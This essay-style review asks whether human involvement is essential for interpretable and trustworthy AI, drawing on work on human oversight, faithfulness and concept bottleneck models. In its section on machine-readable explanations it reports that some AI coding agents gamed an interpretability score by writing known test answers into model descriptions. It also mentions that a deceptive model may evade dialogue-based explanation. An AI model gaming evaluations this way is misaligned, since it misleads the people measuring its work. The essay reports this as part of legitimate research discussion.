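# Is a human in the loop essential for interpretable AI?

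## The claim and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of the resulting models are opaque. A large neural network may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and even its developers usually cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Researchers in interpretable AI look for models whose workings people can follow, and for ways to explain the models that people cannot follow. Researchers and policymakers often claim that AI can be interpretable and trustworthy only if people stay involved in it. This involvement is usually called a "human in the loop".

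### Who makes the claim

Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist who worked for years at the Medical University of Graz, is one of the claim's most persistent advocates. He first proposed adding human intervention to AI in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, but the idea drew little interest. In scilog's profile of him, *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, he recalls that researchers at the time wanted to make everything fully automatic.

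Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, argues that in medicine a person should take part in the learning phase itself, for instance by adjusting how the algorithm measures the distance between two cases. He considers it insufficient for people only to label the data beforehand and check the results afterwards. Fully automatic learning depends on large training sets, but medical ones are often small. For example, CADASIL, a hereditary cause of stroke, affects about 5 people in 100,000. Some problems with medical data are also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. An experienced person can often tell which few of a very large number of options are worth trying. In one of his examples, a user reviews the groups an algorithm has formed and tells it to split one or merge two, and the algorithm then changes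 only that part of the grouping.

Most of this is an argument for better results. The paper presents interpretability mainly as a hope that the interaction will turn the black box into a "glass-box", and it reports no experiment that tests this. One of Holzinger's own observations weakens that hope. He notes that doctors often diagnose reliably without being able to state their rules, and interactive learning could pass such "instinctive" knowledge on to an algorithm. But learning a skill that nobody can put into words doesn't make a model easier to interpret.

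His claim is also more careful than the slogan. He writes that expert knowledge is "sometimes" indispensable and concedes that there was little quantitative evidence for the effectiveness of interactive methods. He still names learning without any human in the loop as the ultimate goal. *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* makes a similarly qualified claim about agriculture and forestry, where an expert can bring in context that algorithms lack, "sometimes—not always, of course". On this view, people make up for a current shortage of data and good algorithms, which is a good reason to involve them now but not to call them essential.

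In a more recent editorial, *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) argue that complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts, because the complexity of large neural networks and generative AI makes them hard for people to understand. They think strategic interventions that combine human-AI collaboration with trustworthy design can still preserve accountability and safety. If they are right, "staying involved" in those contexts cannot mean checking everything.

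An official version of the claim appears in the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group appointed by the European Commission delivered in 2019. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes the group's principle that AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making, foster fundamental rights and "allow for human oversight". The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) supports the group's seven requirements, of which human agency and oversight is the first. But a footnote says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and the main text adds that the less oversight people can exercise, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be. Since developers can partly replace human oversight with testing, oversight is valuable, but no fixed amount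 of it is strictly necessary.

### Three readings of the claim

One example is a lender that uses a model to score loan applications by how likely the applicant is to repay, with a credit officer working alongside the model. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include AI that assesses whether somebody can get a loan to buy an apartment. Holzinger likes to tell an old joke in which a bank advisor refuses a loan and, when the customer asks why, replies that the computer says so.

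What would it mean to say that this lender needs people? There are at least three answers.

1. People must define what counts as interpretable. The scoring model is readable to somebody, perhaps the officer, perhaps the applicant or an auditor, and until one names that somebody the word has no clear content.
2. People must help to build and test the model. An officer who knows that seasonal workers earn little every winter may notice that the model treats a normal January as a sign of financial trouble.
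3. People must supervise the decisions, by approving them, watching them or stepping in.

Each of these needs its own argument, because a lender can have one without the others. Suppose a lender prints its scoring rule on a single page, lets its officers test the rule for a year, and then runs it with nobody watching. People have served as audience and testers, but not as supervisors. A second lender has an officer sign off on every output of a neural network that no one understands. It has a supervisor of sorts but no interpretability. An argument about the meaning of "interpretable" cannot show that sign-offs prevent bad loans, nor does an experiment in which officers miss the model's mistakes show that interpretability has nothing to do with people.

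Human supervision may well depend on interpretability, but a model does not need a supervisor to be readable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that transparency, including explainability and information about a system's uncertainty, may be a prerequisite for effective oversight.

An interpretable model is one whose own workings a given audience can follow, such as a short list of rules or a table of points to add and subtract. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterward, for example "refused mainly because of a short credit history". Faithfulness is the degree to which such an account matches what the model actually computed, and a clear explanation can still be unfaithful. Holzinger's term "causability" means the measurable extent to which an explanation helps a human expert to understand in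 a specific context of use. He holds that no single explanation can serve everyone.

Trustworthiness is a wider concept than interpretability. The EU's expert group considers an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Transparency is one of the seven requirements the group derives from these components, and it does not guarantee the others. For example, a one-page scoring rule that deducts points for an applicant's ethnicity is easy to read but unlawful. Trustworthiness also differs from trust, which is an attitude, and the officer may have great confidence in a bad model. "Interpretable and trustworthy" is therefore two claims, and evidence that a system is interpretable is at best partial evidence that it is trustworthy.

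### Gates and switches

The third reading is also ambiguous, since people can supervise from very different positions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the picture of a person "in" or "on" a loop with the causal question of whether the process would still produce a decision if this person contributed nothing.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no decision takes effect without a person's contribution. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system's decisions take effect by default, but a person can prevent, change or reverse them.

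The distinction corrects an older way of sorting these systems, the levels-of-automation scale. The ten-step version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts on its own. On the scale, this is one step among several, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels. If the lender's credit officer falls ill, for example, nobody gets a loan at level 5, while at level 6 every applicant still gets an answer on time, even though no person has looked at the applications.

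The classification does not depend on how much thought goes into the approval. An officer who must click "approve" is a gate, even if the click has become a reflex. If the officer has no duty to sign but watches closely and lets every decision pass, the officer is an unused switch. Baum and Laux do not regard such watching as idle, because the officer would have resisted a faulty decision, but it does not change the outcome of the decisions that pass.

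Switches also differ in timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish three cases. In the first, a person monitors the system during operation and can intervene before a decision takes effect. This includes a batch of decisions held overnight for review, because a correction can still arrive in time. In the second, a person reviews logs or audits after operation and corrects how the system will behave in future. In the third, a person sets limits in advance and revises them as results come in. Their example is a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for any driver to correct, although a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. They count a setting that nobody can revise later as ordinary design.

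| Position of the credit officer | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Decides each application after seeing the score | No applicant gets an answer |
| On the loop, during operation | Watches decisions before they go out and can veto them | The model's decisions go out |
| On the loop, after operation | Reads last month's refusals and asks for a new cut-off or for retraining | The model carries on unchanged |
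| On the loop, by limits set in advance | Caps the sum that the model may lend and revises the cap later | The model lends under the old cap |

An appeal against a single decision fits this scheme awkwardly. When a refused applicant appeals and the officer reverses the refusal, the correction comes after the decision but affects only that case, not the model's future behaviour. Baum and Laux describe review after the fact as changing the process but not past decisions.

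The classification also depends on which decision is meant. The officer in the first row is a gate if the decision is the loan, but if it is the credit score, the officer gets involved only after it is complete. A lender that describes its officer as "in the loop" therefore needs to specify the process. Baum and Laux point to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

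### Presence, oversight and control

Neither position amounts to human oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene so as to substantially reduce the AI's risks. Gaube and colleagues likewise define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), asks for the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A person who clicks by reflex does not meet any of these definitions.

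Baum and Laux go further and conclude that oversight always means being able to intervene in a process, never having to approve each decision. The European Commission, by contrast, lists human-in-the-loop among the ways to achieve oversight. An officer who must decide every application is part of the process and under pressure to clear the queue, yet is also supposed to judge that process from outside. Baum and Laux warn that this double role brings conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. They recommend that someone else oversee the process from outside. In the layered scheme of Gaube and colleagues, the officer could correct single decisions in real time, a developer could watch for a gradual decline in the model's accuracy, and a compliance officer could enforce legal duties. Baum and Laux read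 Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, as requiring people who are prepared and able to intervene, not merely present.

An officer's causal position also doesn't determine how the officer thinks. One officer reads the file and forms a view before comparing it with the score. Another has worked with the score for ten years and sees applicants in its categories. Both may be gates, or both switches, but only the first offers an independent check. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could have reached the same judgment by other means, and they grant that the answer is a matter of degree.

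Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that people use "human-in-the-loop" for systems that should be called "AI-in-the-loop". They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for cases where the AI makes the decisions and takes human corrections as input, such as a video recommender that people correct when it shows something inappropriate. In their example of "AI-in-the-loop", a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and an AI system points out that the patient has diabetes. The physician is in control and may change the prescription or keep it because the pain is acute. The treatment would go ahead without any AI.

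Baum and Laux use the terms in almost the opposite way. They would place the physician in the loop because she is a gate, since no prescription exists without her. The people who correct the video recommendations are at most switches. A reader told that a system "has a human in the loop" therefore needs to know which definition the writer is using. Baum and Laux's causal test is easier to apply, because one can imagine removing the person and see whether the system would still produce decisions. But unlike Natarajan and colleagues' definition, it doesn't distinguish a gate who controls the decision from one who is powerless. For example, two credit officers may both have to sign every loan. One interviews the applicant and uses the score as one item among many, while the other has ninety seconds per file and must justify every departure from the score in writing. The causal test puts both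 in the loop, though only the first is clearly in control.

Whether the AI or a person is in charge affects how to judge the lender's system. Natarajan and colleagues note that when the AI is in charge, evaluators usually measure its accuracy, and the reliability of the people who advise it becomes a central worry. When a person is in charge, accuracy alone is not enough, and the lender would have to find out whether its officers make better loans with the score than without it. Natarajan and colleagues argue that transparency, explainability and interpretability become crucial in systems where a person is in charge.

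## Whether "interpretable" means interpretable to a person

One argument for keeping people in the loop starts from the meaning of the word "interpretable", so it needs no evidence about how well people perform. It has four steps.

1. A model is interpretable only to some audience.
2. The audience that matters is human.
3. So nobody can specify what interpretability is without referring to people.
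4. So people must stay in the loop.

Steps 1 to 3 are fairly sound but need some qualification. Step 4 does not follow from them, because people can determine what counts as interpretable and then take no part in any decision.

### Readable to whom

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The company's staff can read a formula that is a black box to the judge. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues more generally that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not just whether it is.

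A published model is not necessarily interpretable to a person either. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretable" for several properties, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "two points off for each late payment". The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network will work on a new problem.

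*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also having the other two properties. This isn't quite right under Lipton's definitions. A lender could publish a one-line rule about "variable 17", and an applicant could apply it without knowing what variable 17 is.

Simulatability depends most on the reader. Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the range. For this reason he denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. A deep enough tree, for example, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Algorithmic transparency depends least on the reader, since a proof that training converges is valid whoever reads it. Step 1 is therefore true of simulatability but only partly true of interpretability in general.

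Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", which makes the human audience a matter of definition. Recent attempts at a formal definition make similar choices. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) responds to the view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition because it varies with the user and the task. Its own definition uses symmetries, which are changes that leave something else unaltered, and several of them refer explicitly to a human. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) instead starts from a user with limited powers of reasoning and calls this user a human "without loss of generality", which means its mathematics does not require the user to be a person.

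So the mathematics doesn't require a human audience, and the reason for choosing one has to come from elsewhere. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, gives a reason that applies to law and education, where somebody has to justify a reading of a text and answer for it. He reserves "understanding" for accountable human interpreters and treats a language model's output as a candidate reading. Responsibility is a good reason to care about human readers, but it does not show that a text readable only by machines is meaningless.

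*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who look only for structure that people find readable may overlook other structure that affects what the model does.

### What can be measured without people

If interpretability means interpretability to people, one would expect researchers to test it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation.

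Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people doing real tasks. For a diagnostic system, for instance, researchers would have doctors make diagnoses using the system's explanations, and would check how much these help compared with explanations written by other people. This kind of evaluation provides the strongest evidence and is the most expensive.

Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns the prediction task into a formula:

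Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If credit officers can predict the decisions of the lender's model in 60% of cases without an explanation and in 85% with one, the explanation has a utility of 0.25.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people at all. It scores a formal property that stands in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. Rudin gives a clear example in the objective that her group's rule-finding algorithm, CORELS, minimises:

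share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

For a rule list, size is the number of rules, and λ is the extra error one would accept to have one fewer rule. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a fourth rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A computer can calculate all of this without anyone reading the list.

This is not a clear counterexample to step 3, because somebody still has to decide to measure size. Rudin justifies sparsity by the limits of human cognition, citing the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and adds that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate once someone has validated them, for example in experiments with people. They also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, a question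 that can't be answered by counting alone.

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) argues that the size of the whole model may be the wrong measure of interpretability, because a large model often decides a single case on a few factors. The right measure depends on who needs the explanation, since a refused applicant needs only the factors in her own case, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs the whole model.

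Evidence is mixed on whether interpretability measures computed without people track human understanding. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared explanation methods using both human experiments and automatic metrics. The experiments ranked the methods clearly, but the metrics were unstable and did not match that ranking. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) asked online workers to compare explanations from image classifiers. About 65% found the explanations of a model built on nameable concepts more reasonable than those of a standard model, but making either kind of model sparser had little effect, contrary to the researchers' expectations. However, rating how reasonable an explanation seems is a weaker test than predicting what the model will do.

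Sparsity does better in work on language models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined networks in which most of the adjustable weights are zero. For roughly a quarter of the weights that most affected the output, the researchers found an interpretation that held up on new text. Comparable dense networks had hardly any weights with such a large effect, and interpretations of those generalised poorly. But an earlier study of sparse networks, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), calls the size of a circuit (the part of the network that performs a given task) "only a proxy for interpretability". The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, working through them by hand to check that they carried out algorithms a person could understand.

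Few researchers run such checks. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. The other papers may still have used good measures, since one good experiment could validate a measure for hundreds of later papers. But with so few experiments, researchers have probably not validated most of the measures in use.

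*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) gives an example of validation. The study asked people multiple-choice questions about a mathematical formula's output and about what happens when one variable changes. It used their answers to learn a measure of interpretability, which an algorithm could then use in its search for readable formulas. Step 3 is true in the limited sense that people were essential to creating the measure, though the algorithm could apply it without them.

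### Faithfulness needs no reader

A different objection to step 3 is that one part of interpretability, an explanation's faithfulness to the model, doesn't depend on readers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could already tell whether an explanation was faithful would understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

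Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reasoned.

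Researchers can test faithfulness by experimenting on the model. If an explanation gives a short credit history as the main reason for a refusal, they can remove that item and see whether the score changes. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) regards such tests as the most trustworthy available, but notes that they miss dependencies between features. It also reports that experts tend to prefer explanations that fit their prior beliefs, which is a good reason not to let experts decide which explanation is accurate.

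Faithfulness is central to Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and it can mislead even where the outputs agree, because it may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

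Rudin recommends using a model that is interpretable to begin with, since such a model provides its own explanation. She disputes the common objection that simple models are less accurate when the data is structured and has meaningful features. Her best example is a three-rule list that predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. She concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in areas such as computer vision, where interpretability is also harder to define. Swamy and colleagues accept her criticism of post-hoc explanations but expect developers to keep choosing neural networks, so they propose networks that select a few features for each case and use only those.

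Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers once considered attention, the weights with which a network draws on different parts of a text, to be a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found no plausible way to trace sparse attention back to a small set of influential inputs, and some evidence that sparsity made attention less useful as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness unattainable for explanations in general and want researchers to measure how faithful each one is.

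The objection is right about faithfulness, but faithfulness is only one part of interpretability. A complete printout of a large network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could follow it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate these parts by judging an interpretation on both its descriptive accuracy and its relevancy, and they bring in a human audience only for relevancy.

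### Three cases

Suppose a court publishes Rudin's three-rule list and uses it to decide bail without human oversight. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. A defendant could work out his own result in seconds, so the model is interpretable by almost any standard. The rules are so plain that a reader may well object to predicting an arrest for every 19-year-old man with a clean record, but the objection won't stop a decision unless someone has the power to act on it. Steps 1 to 3 are all true of this list even though there is no human in the loop.

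Now suppose that COMPAS makes the decision instead, and that a judge can veto each result. (Real judges make the decision themselves, with the score as one input.) The judge is on the loop, but her veto does not make the score any more interpretable to her. She may not know, for example, that the score does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. The score also draws on more than 130 factors. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance that a file contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, and the judge has no easy way to see which files are affected. She can still prevent some harm, because she knows things about the case that the score leaves out, but the system remains opaque and her oversight is partial at best.

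The third case is an explanation that only another machine can follow. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It used AI coding agents to design prediction models for other AI systems to read. Each prediction model prints a text description of itself. A language model sees only this text and answers questions about the prediction model, such as what it would predict for a given input. The interpretability score is the share of correct answers. One of the new models predicted almost as well as TabPFN, a strong black-box model, and scored 0.71 on questions the agents had not seen, compared with 0.17 for TabPFN.

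Some of the agents gamed the measure by writing the answers to known test questions into the descriptions. The model that scored 0.71 has a subtler problem with faithfulness. It prints a simplified equation but uses a more precise predictor, so its reader does not see exactly what it computes.

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people. Many of the descriptions are short equations or tables that a person could probably follow. If the agents produced a text that language models could follow but people could not, Doshi-Velez and Kim would have to say it was not interpretable, while on the approach of *Interpretable to Whom?* it would be interpretable to a language model. The second answer is more informative as long as one names the audience. Still, a refused loan applicant would gain nothing from the text unless another system translated it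 faithfully. Human oversight of the model is a separate matter, because a lender could have such a text whether or not it employed people to monitor the model's refusals and reverse bad ones.

### Repairing the last step

The best way to repair step 4 is to appeal to the purpose of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot state everything they want from a system. For example, a lender may want a "fair" model but be unable to define fairness completely. Somebody then has to read the model's reasons and judge whether they are acceptable, so interpretability seems pointless without a person to use it.

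But that person may need to read the model only once. An auditor can study a three-rule list and approve or reject it without seeing a single case. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that a system can do without explanation when its errors are harmless or when people have studied and tested it well enough in practice. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which work without human intervention.

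Rudin's policy proposals would restrict the choice of model but leave open who supervises it. She considers a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the black box. Lipton points out that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a system transparent by adding a person.

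### Understanding through dialogue

People are essential to one conception of interpretability. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand it by conversing with them as a teacher would. Over several turns, the model estimates what the user knows and where they are confused, and uses this to improve the user's understanding of the model. It may offer explanations that the user didn't ask for. A credit officer who understands debt ratios but not how the model treats seasonal income would get a different explanation than a new colleague would.

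Kim and colleagues call this arrangement "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the user's replies are part of the method, so without a user there is no explanation to evaluate. The method is hard to test because every conversation is different, though they suggest that language models could stand in for users to some extent. They offer hypothetical examples but no experiment, so they have not yet shown that people learn more about a model this way than by reading a good written account of it.

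Even here, a person needs to be in the loop only when the model is being explained. The officer could question the model until she understood it well, and the lender could still let it decide every application without her.

The dialogue also has to be faithful, and a patient, well-adapted explanation may be more convincing than accurate. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and they think methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They suggest combining the two by questioning a model while switching parts of it off, then comparing its answers with the observed effects.

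## What people add when interpretable models are built and tested

People can help build and test a model whether or not anyone later supervises its decisions. Developers can time people as they use candidate models, ask them which features a model should ignore, or let them correct the concepts it bases its predictions on. Researchers often call all of this "human-in-the-loop", but they usually mean that people take part in training or testing the model, not in supervising its decisions.

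There is reasonable evidence that human help in building and testing interpretable models is useful, but much weaker evidence that it is essential, partly because many of the experiments used a computer to simulate the person.

### Timing people on candidate models

Developers who want a readable model usually pick a measurable property, such as the number of rules, and keep it small. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, replaced that property with a measurement on people. Their method looks for the model M that maximises

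p(X | M) × p(M)

where X is the data. The first factor is high if M predicts the data accurately enough. The second is a prior, which in statistics expresses a preference among models before one looks at the data. Here the preference is for models whose predictions people can quickly work out by hand. For each input, the model's score is

longest time allowed − average time people took

or zero if the average exceeds the limit, and p(M) is proportional to the average score over many inputs. With a limit of 60 seconds, a decision tree that people apply in 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25.

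Every score requires a user study, so the method is designed to need few of them. A computer trains several hundred models and discards those below an accuracy threshold. People then answer questions about one of the remaining models. A statistical procedure uses their response times to predict how long people would need for similar, untested models, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next model to test is the one with the lowest predicted time minus uncertainty. If one model has a predicted time of 25 seconds, give or take 2, and another 28 seconds, give or take 8, the search picks the second, because 28 minus 8 is lower than 25 minus 2. The second model's predicted time is longer, but people could turn out to answer much faster with it.

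Lage and colleagues ran the search with machine learning graduate students and postdocs. Seven of them worked with decision trees that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and nine with trees that predict whether a mushroom is edible. Each took twelve quizzes of eight questions, ten on models the search had chosen and two on baseline models. Response times fell as the search went on. Practice explains little of this drop, since a person who repeated one quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. But the differences were not statistically significant with so few participants.

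The search selected the tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom task, and the tree with the fewest features for the income task. If that pattern is real, no single measure of size would have suited both tasks.

The researchers had hoped to use paid online workers, but the workers' response times varied too much. In a pilot, 33 workers averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on a tree with longer paths, a difference well within the margin of error. A full search with groups of that size would have cost about $1,000.

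The participants saw only decision trees. For a neural network, the method would show people a small tree that imitates the network around one input, so it would measure how readable that tree is. Lage and colleagues required each such tree to agree with the network on 90% of nearby test points, which still allows the unfaithful explanations that Rudin objects to.

### Marking what a model should ignore

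A model can predict well for a bad reason. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a model of pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of hospital readmission. Patients with asthma are at greater risk, but the ones in this data had received better care. A doctor would notice the mistake at once, but a test on more data from the same hospitals would probably not reveal it.

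Explanatory interactive learning brings this kind of knowledge into training. A person looks at which features the model relies on and marks the ones it should not use, and training then penalises any reliance on them. Ross and colleagues do this by minimising the loss

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that class. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small. The middle term contains the human input, Aₙⱼ, which is 1 if a person has marked feature j as irrelevant in case n and 0 otherwise. The gradient after it measures how much the sum of the logarithms of the model's class probabilities changes when that feature changes slightly. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*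 (2022) restates the same penalty in its account of explanatory interactive learning.

Suppose a lender marks the applicant's postcode as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. With that value, if the gradient for the postcode is 0.02, the mark adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss. If training reduces the gradient to 0.001, the mark adds only 0.001. An unmarked feature adds nothing, however much the model depends on it.

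To test this, Ross and colleagues put a small grey patch in a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on normal digits. No annotator took part, since the researchers had inserted the patches themselves and knew where they were. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can find and mark such flaws in real data.

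Marking examples takes work, but it can reduce the amount of data needed for training. With simple coloured images, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, to make the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty marked examples were enough if every round of training included some of them. In one comparison, marking reduced the number of examples needed for 95% accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100.

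The same paper describes a method that needs no marks. The computer trains a model, then trains another with a penalty for using the features the first relied on most, and repeats the process. On the digits with patches, one repetition restored normal accuracy. An expert should still choose among the resulting models, but comparing a handful of models is much less work than marking a thousand images.

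More recently, Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025), in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, had 14 people steer training by hand. Participants saw a map of how a network arranged its examples, coloured by class, and dragged points or whole groups to where they thought they belonged. Training then used both the correct answers and the participant's arrangement. Geissler and colleagues report better accuracy and faster training than without this guidance. However, participants could see each example's class, and their strategies included pulling classes apart and making them more compact. A fixed formula that rewards compact, well-separated classes might have achieved much the same.

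### Correcting a named concept

A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, then predicts from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts such as bone spurs, and another identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour. A person who disagrees with one of the estimates can overwrite it and see how the prediction changes.

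Suppose a lender's model estimates three concepts from an applicant's bank statements and combines them as follows:

score = 1 − 3 × (income has collapsed) − 2 × (missed payments) − 1 × (high debt)

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of repayment, and the lender approves any loan with a probability above 50%. A fruit picker applies in January, and the model estimates the three concepts at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The score is 1 − 2.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −2.1, which gives a probability of 11%, so the lender refuses the loan. The credit officer knows that fruit pickers earn little every winter and changes the first concept from 0.9 to 0. The score rises to 0.6 and the probability to 65%, so the lender grants the loan.

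The correction affects only this application. The model's parameters stay the same, so the next fruit picker will get the same wrong estimate unless someone retrains the model. Correcting concepts is therefore closer to supervising decisions than to building a model. People help to build the model by naming the concepts and labelling the training examples.

Labelling is the main burden. Ten concepts for each of the 36,369 X-rays come to more than 360,000 labels, and some require scarce expertise. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) notes that in a set of chest X-rays anyone can recognise a fracture or a support device, while other concepts need a nurse or physician and some need a radiologist. Concept models can also be less accurate than standard networks. They were slightly more accurate on the knee X-rays, but on the birds the standard network misidentified 17.5%, compared with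 about 24% for a model that learned its concepts separately from the species and 19.9% for one that learned both together.

### Simulated corrections and real ones

Koh and colleagues found that correcting a model's concept values improved accuracy substantially, but they simulated the person making the corrections by copying the right values from the dataset. Papers from 2026 still do much the same. On bird images, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the model's values for every concept the dataset listed as present, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected about 61% of the errors but also made about 10% of the correct predictions wrong, even though the information about the concepts was true.

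*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which replaces the concept list with a written description, reports gains of 12 to 14 points from "human intervention" on the classes the model most often got wrong. The test added the correct class's top-ranked concept to each description, which a real person could be sure of doing only if they already knew the answer.

Such simulations may give better results on the bird dataset than real people would. In the version that most researchers use, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that this introduces artefacts. If most crows have black wings, every crow gets that label, even one whose wings are out of view. A simulated correction thus supplies information about the species that a person looking at the photograph may not have.

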